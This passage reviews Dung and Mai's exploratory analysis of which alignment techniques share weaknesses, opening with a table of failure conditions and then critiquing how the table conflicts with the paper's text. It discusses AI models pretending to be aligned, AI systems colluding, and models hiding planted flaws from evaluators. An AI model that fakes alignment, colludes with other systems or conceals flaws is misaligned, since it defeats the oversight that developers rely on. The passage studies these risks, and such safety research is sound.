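| Condition | Vulnerable techniques | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in development | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
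| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave widely | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Lessons from alignment training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

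Dung and Mai based these judgements on published research and their own reasoning about how each technique works. They consider RLHF vulnerable to extreme capability, because people can't reliably rate answers they don't understand, but safe from collusion, because it involves no second AI. Debate should expose a model that is pretending, since mathematical results show that honest debaters can win under idealised conditions. But a human judge might not understand a debate between superintelligent systems at all.

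RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit easily into current training methods, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. Using all three may therefore add much less protection than three independent layers would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better because the only weakness they share is dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, although they knew of no highly capable general-purpose system that used debate. According to the table, representation engineering and Scientist AI share no definite weakness. But Scientist AI would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies might not build it.

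Some of the ratings conflict with the paper's text. The table rates pretence and collusion as not being problems for iterated amplification, but the text describes both as risks. Counting them would raise its number of weaknesses from two to four. The text also describes extreme capability as a definite weakness of Scientist AI, while the table marks it as unclear. One passage does not account for the generalisation problem for representation engineering described elsewhere in the text.

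Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it includes no experiments. They count a technique as vulnerable if it has any "non-negligible" chance of failing under a condition, so they treat a 2% chance and a 90% chance the same. Techniques with the same weakness may also fail on different occasions, as some programs with a shared mistake did in the launch interceptor experiment. Conversely, two techniques could share a weakness that isn't among the seven they consider.

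The result also depends on which techniques Dung and Mai chose. Three of the seven use similar training methods, so some overlap was inevitable. They left out monitoring, testing before release and governance, which may fail for different reasons. Their table gives developers a good list of shared causes to investigate, but it can't provide a probability for a safety case.

Researchers could come closer to estimating a probability by training many models with known flaws, applying the techniques separately and together, and counting the flaws that remain. The planted flaws would have to resemble those that arise naturally, which is hard to check when a model hides its flaws well.
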